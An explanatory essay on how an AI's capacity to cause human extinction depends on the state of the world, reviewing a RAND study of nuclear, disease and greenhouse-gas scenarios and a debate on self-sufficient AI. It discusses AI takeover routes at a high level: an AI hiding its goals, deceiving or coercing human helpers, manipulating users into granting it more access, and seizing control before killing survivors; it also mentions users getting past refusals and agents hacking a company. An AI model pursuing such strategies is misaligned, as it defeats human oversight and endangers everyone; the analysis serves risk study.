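# Why the capability to cause human extinction depends on the state of the world, not only on the AI

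## What it means for an AI to be able to kill everyone

Human extinction from artificial intelligence would be the death of every living human, caused by AI systems acting alone or with the help of people. Whether a given AI could do this depends both on how capable it is and on the state of the world: how many robots there are, how much industry runs without people, who can use a biology laboratory, who would be willing to help, and how good human defences are. These conditions change from year to year, so an AI that could not cause extinction in one year might be able to in another.

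The idea that AI could kill everyone reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Hindustan Times, *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*). The post got more than 110 million views, according to Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A day later he was backed by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried that AI systems that improve themselves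 could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans.

Taken literally, Hubinger's statement that AI "could" kill everyone gives a better than 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to do so. Axios read him as giving the chance that AI actually does it, which is probably what he meant. These two probabilities can be very different. For example, one forecaster might be sure that AI will soon have the ability but think it will almost certainly be friendly, while another expects hostile AI but doubts it could kill everyone. Both might put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%, and you couldn't tell from that number that they disagree about nearly everything that matters for prevention.

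The numbers are also not based on any measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has given a probability of 10% to 20%, but has also said that such estimates are wild guesses. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. A reader who agrees with them may still want to know what it means for an AI to be able to kill everyone, because a forecast of extinction assumes that ability.

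### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

People who give odds of "doom" mean different things by the word. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Human extinction means that no humans are left alive. In a civilisational collapse, people survive but lose much of the industry, technology and organisation that now support them. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not anyone has died.

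*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, preprint, 8 October 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions and adds that collapse and loss of control count as existential only if they are permanent. These outcomes can overlap, but one can also occur without the others. For example, people could stay numerous and prosperous under AI systems they could not overrule.

It is easy to miss the difference between a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". There are about eight billion humans, so a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of them would leave about eight million alive.

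This is why extinction needs its own argument. Humans live on every continent, in very different circumstances, and many depend much less than others on power grids and global trade. Survivors of a disaster move, ration, improvise and learn what to avoid. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need a further mechanism to eliminate all the survivors. They also argue that a population too small or too damaged to reproduce itself is not yet extinct, and that predicting its extinction requires assumptions about medicine and the remaining technology.

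These considerations don't rule out extinction or show that a collapse must come first. Dispersal protects people better against a disaster that ends than against an adversary that remains and keeps searching for survivors. This is one reason to discuss loss of control here, even though it is a different outcome from extinction. A good argument for loss of control is not by itself an argument for extinction, but much of the September debate conflated the two.

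### Skill, access and goals

Someone who says that an AI cannot kill everyone might mean that it does not know how, that it knows how but cannot get access to the equipment, or that it would never try. The first claim would become false if the model improved enough, the second if it gained the necessary connection to the outside world, and the third if its goals changed in the wrong way.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, has technical terms for an AI's skill, access and goals. A system's *absolute capabilities*, or skill, are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of resources and opportunities. Its *available affordances*, or access, are the resources and opportunities it really has. These include the systems, equipment, money and people it can actually use, but not its skill in using them. Its *propensities* are its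 tendencies to do one thing rather than another. They correspond roughly to goals, though a tendency need not come from anything as definite as a goal. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had the skill to carry out harmful requests without the propensity. It usually refused them, but users who found a way around the refusals showed that it could carry them out.

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the *general* ability to serve but lacks the *specific* ability, which she would have if she stood at the service line with everything she needed. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies this distinction to AI models. Its examples of claims about models,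 such as that GPT-4 is able to pass a bar exam, are about general abilities. The claim that AI could kill all humans describes a present danger only if it is specific, meaning that AI would succeed with things as they stand. As a general claim, it means that there are some circumstances in which AI would succeed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes between *narrow* and *wide* abilities. An agent's narrow abilities depend only on its internal make-up, so exact duplicates always share them. Its wide abilities also depend on its surroundings. The ability to kill everyone is a wide ability, so an AI in a world full of robots could have it even if an identical copy in a world without robots does not.

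Some philosophers would resist talking this way. If the lock on a door is changed, a key that used to open the door no longer does, even though the key itself is the same. Philosophers disagree about whether the key has lost a power. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can gain or lose them through changes elsewhere. Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic, and Seungbae Park, in a reply to McKitrick, disputes both her definition and her examples. A defender of the intrinsic view can reasonably say that the key keeps the power to open locks of a certain shape, and that the door no longer has such a lock. On either view, the person behind the door has to look at the lock to find out whether the key will open it.

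A common account, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats, says that a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Philosophers call this the conditional analysis and have raised many objections to it. For example, someone terrified of spiders might succeed in picking one up if she tried, but be unable to try, so it sounds wrong to say she has the ability. This feature of the analysis is useful for thinking about AI risk. An AI that training has made unwilling to cause harm still has the ability if it would succeed on trying, and that is the right verdict because further training or a clever user might remove the unwillingness. The condition "if it tried" sets goals aside so that one can ask about the AI's skill and the state of the world.

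An AI's access can change over time. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's *contextual* capabilities, which are what it can do right now, from its *reachable* capabilities, which include what it could do after obtaining more affordances. Their example is a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Addition is a reachable capability for this model, but not a contextual one, because it can find a calculator online. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) raises the more worrying possibility that advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances. A list of what an AI can initially access may therefore understate what it could do later. The most serious difficulty for the view that the state of the world matters is that an AI might be skilled enough to obtain anything it lacked.

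### The extinction threshold

A little notation keeps these things apart. Let *a* stand for an AI's capability, meaning its skill. Let *w* stand for the state of the world when the AI starts: everything outside the AI that affects whether it could succeed, including the access it begins with. Then

P(a, w) = the chance that the best plan open to an AI of capability a, in world w, ends in human extinction.

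The chance is conditional on the AI trying, and it needs a time limit, say ten years, because an outcome that is very unlikely within a decade may be likely within a thousand years. The "best plan" is the one most likely to succeed among those the AI could find and follow. A plan may include steps for gaining more access, so *w* describes the world only at the start.

An AI is *extinction-capable* in world *w* if P(a, w) reaches some stated level p₀. The *extinction threshold* is the least capability that does so:

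T(w) = the smallest a for which P(a, w) ≥ p₀.

Somebody has to choose p₀, and the choice affects which AIs count as able to kill everyone. In a weak sense of "able", anyone who rolls a six was able to roll it, and an AI with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is able to do so. Setting a minimum probability rules out this sense. Two people can still agree on every fact about an AI and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, because one sets p₀ at 1% and the other at 50%.

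Because the threshold T depends on the state of the world, *w*, an AI can cross it in two ways. Either *a* rises while *w* stays fixed, or *w* changes so that T(*w*) falls below *a*, even though the AI is unchanged. The function P(*a*, ·), which gives the AI's chances of killing everyone in each possible world, depends only on the AI, but its value in the actual world also depends on what that world is like.

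The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A plan has four steps, and each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Compared with world 1, world 2 has more machinery within the AI's reach and weaker defences.

| Step | An AI in world 1 | The same AI in world 2 | An abler AI in world 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the access the plan needs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
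| Act at scale before people stop it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reach every human population | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overcome the survivors' efforts to adapt | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, in world 1 and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 18%, in world 2. If p₀ is 10% and this plan is the best one available, the same AI is extinction-capable in world 2 but not in world 1. No single step is more than five times as likely in world 2, but the gains multiply, so the total is 180 times as high. The last column shows the more familiar case, in which the world stays the same and a better AI crosses the threshold, at 12%.

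### Where multiplication misleads

When the probabilities of several steps are multiplied, each must be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but people tend to estimate each step separately. Suppose human defences are equally likely to be generally weak or generally strong, and each of four steps has a 0.9 chance of success if they are weak and 0.1 if they are strong. An analyst who looks at one step at a time gives each the average, 0.5, and gets about 6% for all four. The correct answer is about 33%, because the steps tend to succeed together if defences are weak. Estimating steps separately can also make the result too high, because an early success that alerts everyone makes the later steps harder than they look in isolation.

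Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A plan with one chance in a thousand, tried a hundred times, has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and failures leave the AI no worse off. Neither condition is very likely to hold exactly. A failed attempt to kill everyone would probably be noticed, and the next one would meet better defences. But an attempt that fails unnoticed at its first step might leave the AI only slightly worse off.

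A single chain of steps also leaves out alternatives. If an AI has two independent ways of completing a step, each with a 0.1 chance of success, and can try the second when the first fails, the step has a 0.19 chance of success. The "best plan" in the definition therefore has to mean a strategy that includes fallbacks, and the estimate from any single chain is only a lower bound. An analyst can make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing the chain into many small steps, since twenty steps with a seemingly generous 0.8 chance each multiply out to about 1%.

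An AI can be strong in some skills and weak in others, so its capability is not really one number. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a "less capable" system may have learned abilities that a "more capable" one lacks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026, in remarks quoted by CBS News, that to be very useful or very dangerous an AI need not match all human capabilities and "just needs to surpass enough of them". Which capabilities are enough depends on the state of the world. Suppose one AI is brilliant at engineering and poor at dealing with people, and another has the opposite strengths. The first may be closer to being able to kill everyone if robots are plentiful, and the second may be closer if robots are scarce but people are easy to recruit. Many different combinations of skills could be just enough, and no single one is the lowest. This makes it hard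 to say in advance which system would be the "minimum viable exterminator", as some writers call the first AI able to kill everyone.

Sienicki and Sienicki attempt much the same separation using a different list of factors. For an AI acting on its own, they list capability, autonomy, access, persistence (how long and how continuously a process runs) and strategic competence (skill at dealing with opponents who respond). They add the weakness of the surrounding safeguards and how far the system's behaviour departs from what its makers intended. Capability and strategic competence are kinds of skill, access is a category of its own, departure from intention roughly corresponds to goals, and the safeguards are part of the world. Autonomy and persistence don't fit into a single category, because they depend partly on what the model can manage and partly on how people have set it up.

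Their list has limits, some of which they state. They say it is not a checklist, because a system with little autonomy could still do great harm in the hands of a malicious user, and they warn against multiplying the factors into one universal formula. They do not specify the functions that connect the factors, so the scheme cannot show whether any actual system is dangerous or safe. P(a, w) cannot show this either, because nobody has measured it. The list also covers all three of their permanent outcomes together, although extinction requires the most from an attacker.

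Discussing real cases requires breaking *w* into parts. Five parts come up often, and some of them are also among the four requirements in a 2025 RAND study. Robots matter because an AI with no people working for it needs machines to do physical work. Whether an AI could outlast the people who now keep it running depends on automated infrastructure, meaning power stations, factories and data centres that run without staff. Laboratories matter because a design has no physical effect until someone or something carries out the bench work. Helpers are people who carry out steps for an AI because they are willing, paid, deceived or coerced, and they can stand in for machines it lacks. Human defences include everything that prevents, detects or stops an attack or keeps people alive through one. Of the five, only defences raise the threshold as they grow.

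## RAND's 2025 study of three ways an AI might cause extinction

Few of the people who argue about whether AI could kill everyone have worked through the ways it might happen and done the calculations. Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon did so at RAND, an American policy institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. They published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the dangers of AI, cites it. Vermeer, a physical scientist and the lead author, gave a shorter account in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

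The team tried to refute the claim that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. One convincing scenario would disprove this. The team looked for one in nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, which people already regard as threats to the species.

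The word "conclusively" makes the claim easy to defend, because a scenario that would probably, but not certainly, kill everyone does not refute it. Although the study could have found an extinction threat, three failed attempts to refute the claim cannot show that no such threat exists.

Even so, RAND's method has an advantage over the forecasts that were widely reported in September 2026, because readers can check figures such as the number of warheads and point to any that seems wrong. Nobody can test a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of doom often aren't. Vermeer said much the same in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026),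 calling the forecasts "prophecies" that rest on "critical untestable assumptions".

Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try. P(a, w) expresses the same question. They didn't specify how capable the AI was, and they assumed a world with roughly the arsenals, industries and people of 2025.

### Nuclear war

The team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. Humans live in too many places for the warheads to hit them all, and there are too few warheads for fallout to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet, an effect called nuclear winter, but even an attacker trying to raise as much ash as possible would raise less than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

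This argument assumes that the AI controls every nuclear warhead. If all of them together are not enough to cause extinction, it doesn't matter how the AI obtained them, and a smarter AI with the same warheads would do little better. The conclusion depends on the size of the arsenals, where people live and grow food, and the science of nuclear winter.

The comparison with the dinosaurs shows that a nuclear war would raise less ash than the catastrophe that killed them, but humans might not survive every milder catastrophe. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarly literature, some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. RAND (2024), a report for the US government, had also assessed nuclear war, along with asteroids, pandemics and other dangers. One of its headings calls nuclear war unlikely to pose a risk of human extinction. However,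 Lathrop and Moon worked on both RAND reports, so the 2024 report is not an independent check on the 2025 one.

The full 2025 study also considers how an AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control without permission. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that published a critique a month later, pointed out that the team took deception and unauthorised control seriously as risks. These fall short of extinction risks only because the team thinks a single nuclear winter would leave survivors, so the finding gives little reason to think launch systems are safe.

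### Engineered disease

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Another 99.5% of the survivors would have to die to bring their number down to 4,000.

The 800,000 survivors would be scattered, though. If one person in ten thousand survived at random, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors and most villages would have none. Even if there were enough survivors in total, they might not be able to find one another and raise children. But the figure is based on everyone catching the disease, and a community that cut itself off in time could survive whole.

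These isolated communities are the main reason the team did not find a conclusive threat. Vermeer writes that engineered disease could probably approach 100% lethality and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But people would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would still need a way to reach them. The team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

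Another obstacle is that AI runs on power stations and data centres that people maintain. The team expected this infrastructure to "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, The Sociable reports. An AI that attacked in this way would cut off its own power and computing before it had killed everyone.

Both obstacles depend on the state of the world and could change. A community can isolate itself only if it hears of the danger early, can feed itself and can keep others out. Better pandemic defences would strengthen this obstacle. The infrastructure would shut down only because it depends on people, so automation would weaken the second obstacle.

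### Potent greenhouse gases

The team thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people would move to wherever remained habitable, even if that meant the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave humans nowhere on Earth to live.

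The team's reasons for optimism do not apply to this scenario. Living in many places protects people from bombs and disease, but it would not protect them if the whole planet became too hot. The team called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They did not conclude that the hypothesis was false, because it was unclear to them how AI would be instrumental in causing the disaster.

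The comparison with plastic shows that industry could physically produce the amount required, but the plastics industry is too large to hide. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale while concealing its intentions, its actions and their effects. The effects may be the hardest to conceal, since scientists can measure a gas that stays in the air for centuries. RAND's conclusion about this scenario therefore depends on how much the chemical industry can make and how closely people monitor the industry and the atmosphere.

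The RAND team left open whether disease could cause human extinction, and found that releasing greenhouse gases would be a real extinction threat if someone could do it. The Los Angeles Times column that quoted Vermeer acknowledged that the team could not rule out extinction threats, but added that the team thought such threats "probably should be" ruled out, which is not what the study found.

They also conceded that a capable adversary might use several methods together. The survivors left by any one method are then less reassuring, because the next method would only have to kill those people. How much a second method adds depends on whether the same people tend to survive both. As an invented example, suppose each of two disasters leaves one person in a thousand alive. If surviving one is unrelated to surviving the other, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people live through both.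 If the same remote communities survive both, about eight million do. The team also worried that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could eventually follow even a disaster that left enough people to recover.

### The four requirements

Vermeer says that an AI's attempt to wipe out humanity would fail if it lacked any of four things. He calls them all capabilities, but they seem to differ in how much each depends on the AI and how much on the state of the world.

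| What the AI would need | The AI's part | The world's part |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | Its goals | Small, apart from people who might give it the goal |
| Control of key physical systems | Skill in gaining and using control | Which systems exist, what connects to them and how well people guard them |
| Human help and concealment | Skill in persuading and deceiving | Who would help, and how closely others are watching |
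| Continuing without people | Skill in running and repairing machines | Robots, power stations and factories that work without staff |

Of RAND's requirements, only the goal of causing extinction is mainly a property of the AI, and a goal is not an ability. RAND includes it because none of the three disasters could cause extinction by accident. But a study of whether an AI could cause extinction if it tried has to assume the AI has that goal.

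The other three depend on both the AI and the world, and continuing without people depends the most on the world. An AI may be excellent at managing automated power stations, but it can only use that skill if such stations exist. It might be able to get one built, but that would take time and probably require people or robots, so it would depend on the world too.

Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Based on the sorting above, a developer could create an AI with all the necessary skills, but whether it could keep operating without humans would also depend on what robot makers, power companies and others had done. Tests of a model can measure the skill each requirement involves, but not whether the AI meets the requirement.

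The requirements are also less rigid than Vermeer suggests. In the disease scenario, according to The Sociable, the AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world. For greenhouse gases, the team's minimum list contains the goal of causing extinction, large-scale chemical production and concealment, but not survival without human maintainers, so an AI might not need all four capabilities for every kind of attack. The omission makes some sense, because the gases would stay in the atmosphere even if the AI stopped running.

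The Los Angeles Times column reported that all three threats "require human action". This is roughly right today, but it leaves out the robots in RAND's condition. A reader could conclude that AI will never be able to act without human help, when the study says only that AI needs either human helpers or machines that can replace them.

### If arsenals, monitoring or robots changed

RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons applies to arsenals of about the present size. During the Cold War the world had several times as many warheads, so the argument would have been weaker then, regardless of the AI's capabilities. It would become weaker again if countries built their arsenals back up. Vermeer's article doesn't give the number of warheads at which the conclusion would change, so readers can't tell how far present arsenals are from that number.

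For greenhouse gases, monitoring may matter more than any property of the AI. If inspectors could reliably detect dangerous production early, an AI would have to defeat them first. Without monitoring, RAND's "potential falsification" would be much closer to an actual falsification. Monitoring also matters for disease, because early warning gives people time to isolate.

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three are changes to the world that would raise the extinction threshold, and they would also protect people from threats posed by other people.

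He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He may be right, but the three case studies don't establish this because they don't estimate the benefits. Someone could accept every number in the study and still want to slow AI development because they believe human extinction is becoming easier for a hostile AI to cause each year.

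More robots would affect several of the requirements at once. They are physical systems that an AI might control, they could replace human helpers, and they could do the maintenance that people now do. A little arithmetic shows what this means for defence. Let *h* be the chance that an AI gets enough human help to do the physical work it needs, and *r* the chance that robots could do the work instead. If the two are independent, the chance that the work gets done is

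h + r − hr.

If *h* is 0.1 and there are no suitable robots, the chance is 0.1, and perfect protection against AI persuasion would reduce it to zero. If *h* is still 0.1 but *r* is 0.9, the chance is 0.91, and the same protection would reduce it only to 0.9. A defence that works well in a world with few robots could therefore be nearly useless in one with many, even against the same AI.

The threat from robots depends on how many can do varied work and how easily an AI could take them over. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a later RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) are most worried about robots that are mobile and dexterous and carry enough computing power to run advanced AI. They warn that millions of these might be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and want designers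 to favour specialised machines and include only the functions a job requires.

Such rules would make the world safer from an AI without changing the AI, but Vermeer and colleagues don't think they would be easy to adopt. The features that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful, and bans are hard to enforce. The researchers also think it will probably be too late to start building the necessary institutions once the technology arrives. Their paper is mainly about attacks on the United States, and a world with enough robots for a terrible attack might still have too few to cause human extinction.

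### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory raised a more fundamental objection to the study. RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone directly, but people usually seize power by showing enough strength to make resistance look pointless, rather than by killing all their new subjects. An AI could take control of the world in the same way, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory concludes that an AI could put humanity at risk of extinction much more easily than RAND supposed.

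The RAND study gives the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 as an example of taking control of a country by killing a small share of its people. By the study's figures, the bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the country surrendered. The study adds that an AI might not need force at all, because it could shape what people believe or pay them to cooperate.

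In terms of probabilities, let C be the event that the AI gains control and E the event of extinction. Along this route,

P(C and E) = P(C) × P(E | C),

and the Observatory's claim is that P(E | C) is close to 1 if the AI wants extinction. If so, the size of the world's arsenals and the number of isolated communities hardly matter, because the AI can take as long as it needs to deal with them. What matters is P(C).

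The Rotterdam example supports this less well than it seems to, because Germany had invaded the Netherlands four days earlier and its soldiers were already fighting there when the bombs fell. Making the final threat killed 1,150 people, and the threat was credible because an army backed it up. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The Dutch also surrendered expecting that most of them would live. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would have no such reason to give up, so the AI would have to hide its goal until resistance was hopeless, which is RAND's concealment requirement.

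The way the occupation ended partly supports the Observatory's view. It ended in 1945 only because armies from elsewhere defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be nobody outside its control to defeat it.

Some readers of the critique were unconvinced. One argued that loss of control does not make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, and that the Observatory was unfairly changing the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods of extinction. The reply was that control plainly does make killing easier, since whoever rules a population can turn some of its people against the rest, and people have carried out many genocides with simple technology.

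The complaint about goalposts is partly right. If taking control leads to extinction, then it is a method of extinction, and a study of whether AI could kill everyone should consider it. But the Observatory also regards loss of control as the most important danger in its own right, and RAND was not studying that. The genocides show how much killing a ruler can organise with the help of people who expect to survive. Nobody has organised the killing of everyone, including the helpers. An AI that relied on people would eventually have to kill its last helpers by some other means, or deceive them to the end.

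The Observatory had argued that a future AI need not limit itself to three known dangers, and that RAND was trying to predict the plans of something far smarter than its own researchers. Another reader replied that even a very smart AI would have a limited set of tools, and thought that the critics should produce a method RAND had overlooked. This is a fair challenge, but anyone who found a workable method would have good reason not to publish it, so the failure to produce one is weaker evidence than it would be in most other disputes.

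The claim that an AI could take any length of time also needs care. Suppose that in each year of its rule the AI has a small chance *e* of killing everyone, and people have a small chance *k* of taking back control for good. If these chances stay constant, the probability that extinction comes first is about

e / (e + k).

With both at 1% a year, the probability is one half, even if the AI has a billion years. If *k* falls to 0.01% a year, the probability rises to 99%. Waiting helps the AI only if its control is very secure. The Observatory's conclusion depends heavily on its assumption that control, once lost, would probably stay lost.

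A slow route to extinction also doesn't support a forecast of extinction within ten years. An AI that took over in the ninth year and killed the last human two centuries later would have caused human extinction, but it would not count as extinction-capable under a ten-year limit. RAND and the Observatory may agree more about what an AI could do within a decade than about what could happen after that.

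The Observatory's argument does make some of RAND's facts less important. An AI that ruled the world could have more weapons made, end the monitoring and order the construction of robots, so the obstacles it faced at the start would not protect people for long. But it would first have to win control, and how hard that is also depends on the state of the world, including which decisions people have handed over to AI, which systems they have connected to it, and whether they could still disconnect it. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that "we are handing over more and more power" as AI automates the economy. If he is right, taking control could become easier each year for an AI of fixed ability.

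Taking control from humanity would still require less capability than causing the extinction that RAND studied, and existing systems may not be capable of even that. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But the report came out in February, and that summer 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, an incident the Los Angeles Times mentions. The hack doesn't show that such systems could take over the world, but it is a reason not to treat the February judgement as settled.

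Governments would also fight back. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a response. Even an AI that defeated every such response would need electricity, spare parts and repairs for as long as it ruled. If it depended on people for these, it would have to keep those people alive until machines could do the work.

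## Whether an AI could keep running without people

People disagree about how soon machines could do that work. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, moderated by Clara Collier and published in Asterisk magazine. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots.

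Their subject was *self-sufficient AI*, a term Cotra had defined that January in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It means a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wanted a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term so vague that some people already apply it to existing models.

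Such a population would have to do mostly physical work. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and repair the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they could first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. The robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. Robots wear out, so the AIs would also need factories to make robots and mines to supply the factories. Over longer periods they would have to cope with shortages, with pollution and heat from their own industry, and with solar disturbances called geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

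The definition of self-sufficiency includes the machinery, so an AI's skill alone cannot make it self-sufficient. Cotra imagines an AI with the skill to run its whole supply chain, in a world where people still build and maintain the power stations. If everyone died, that AI might lose power before it could build the robots it needed. The same AI would be self-sufficient if the robots were already at work.

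Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for killing everyone, since AIs that killed the last human before they could keep running without people "would be taking themselves down with us". RAND similarly requires that an AI be able to continue without people. Cotra still thinks people are at risk before then, because an AI might control the world while relying on people for physical work, and might trick or force them into building the machines that would replace them.

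### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably carry on for centuries. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that a self-sufficient AI will exist within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never exists at 10% or 20%.

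Cotra and Lee agree about the present more than these numbers suggest. Both accept that companies already make humanoid robots and that these are much less capable than human workers. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the labour of tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't object. Lee has even said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose disagreements about extinction were mostly about forecasts and causes and rarely about current facts.

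Lee's caution comes from watching simple robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's wheeled robots delivering lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profits slowed their spread. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects it to take years more before most taxis are driverless. He doesn't think anyone is close to a prototype humanoid with all of a person's physical abilities, and he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

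Cotra thinks AI companies will move faster than lunch deliveries did. They are already trying to automate their own research, they sell few things that regulators must approve, and they could buy or build any part of the supply chain that lagged behind. Once AI is able to do the work, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay its adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Her argument is persuasive for chip design but less so for mines and power stations, which take years to build no matter who owns them.

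### Hands, repairs and know-how

Humanoid robots might be of little use today because they have bad brains or bad bodies. Cotra leans towards brains, which she thinks were also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies fall well short too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Collier brought up roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record the signals a robot would need to learn from. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot can make up for a poor sense with other sensors, as self-driving cars make up for inferior cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers).

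Which of them is right determines whether a more skilled AI could do more physical work with existing robots. If robots are held back by their software, every humanoid already in a warehouse or showroom would become more useful as soon as someone loaded better software. If they are held back by their hands, even a much smarter AI would have to wait for somebody to design and build better robots. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

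He worries at least as much about durability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions and can heal small injuries such as a cut finger. No company will want a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

Robots' durability would matter more in a world without people than it does to companies now, because robots would have to do the repairs. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making the spare parts, a fifth of all robot labour goes on upkeep and the rest is available for mines and power stations. If each repair takes 120 hours, the robots cannot maintain themselves, and adding more of them doesn't help.

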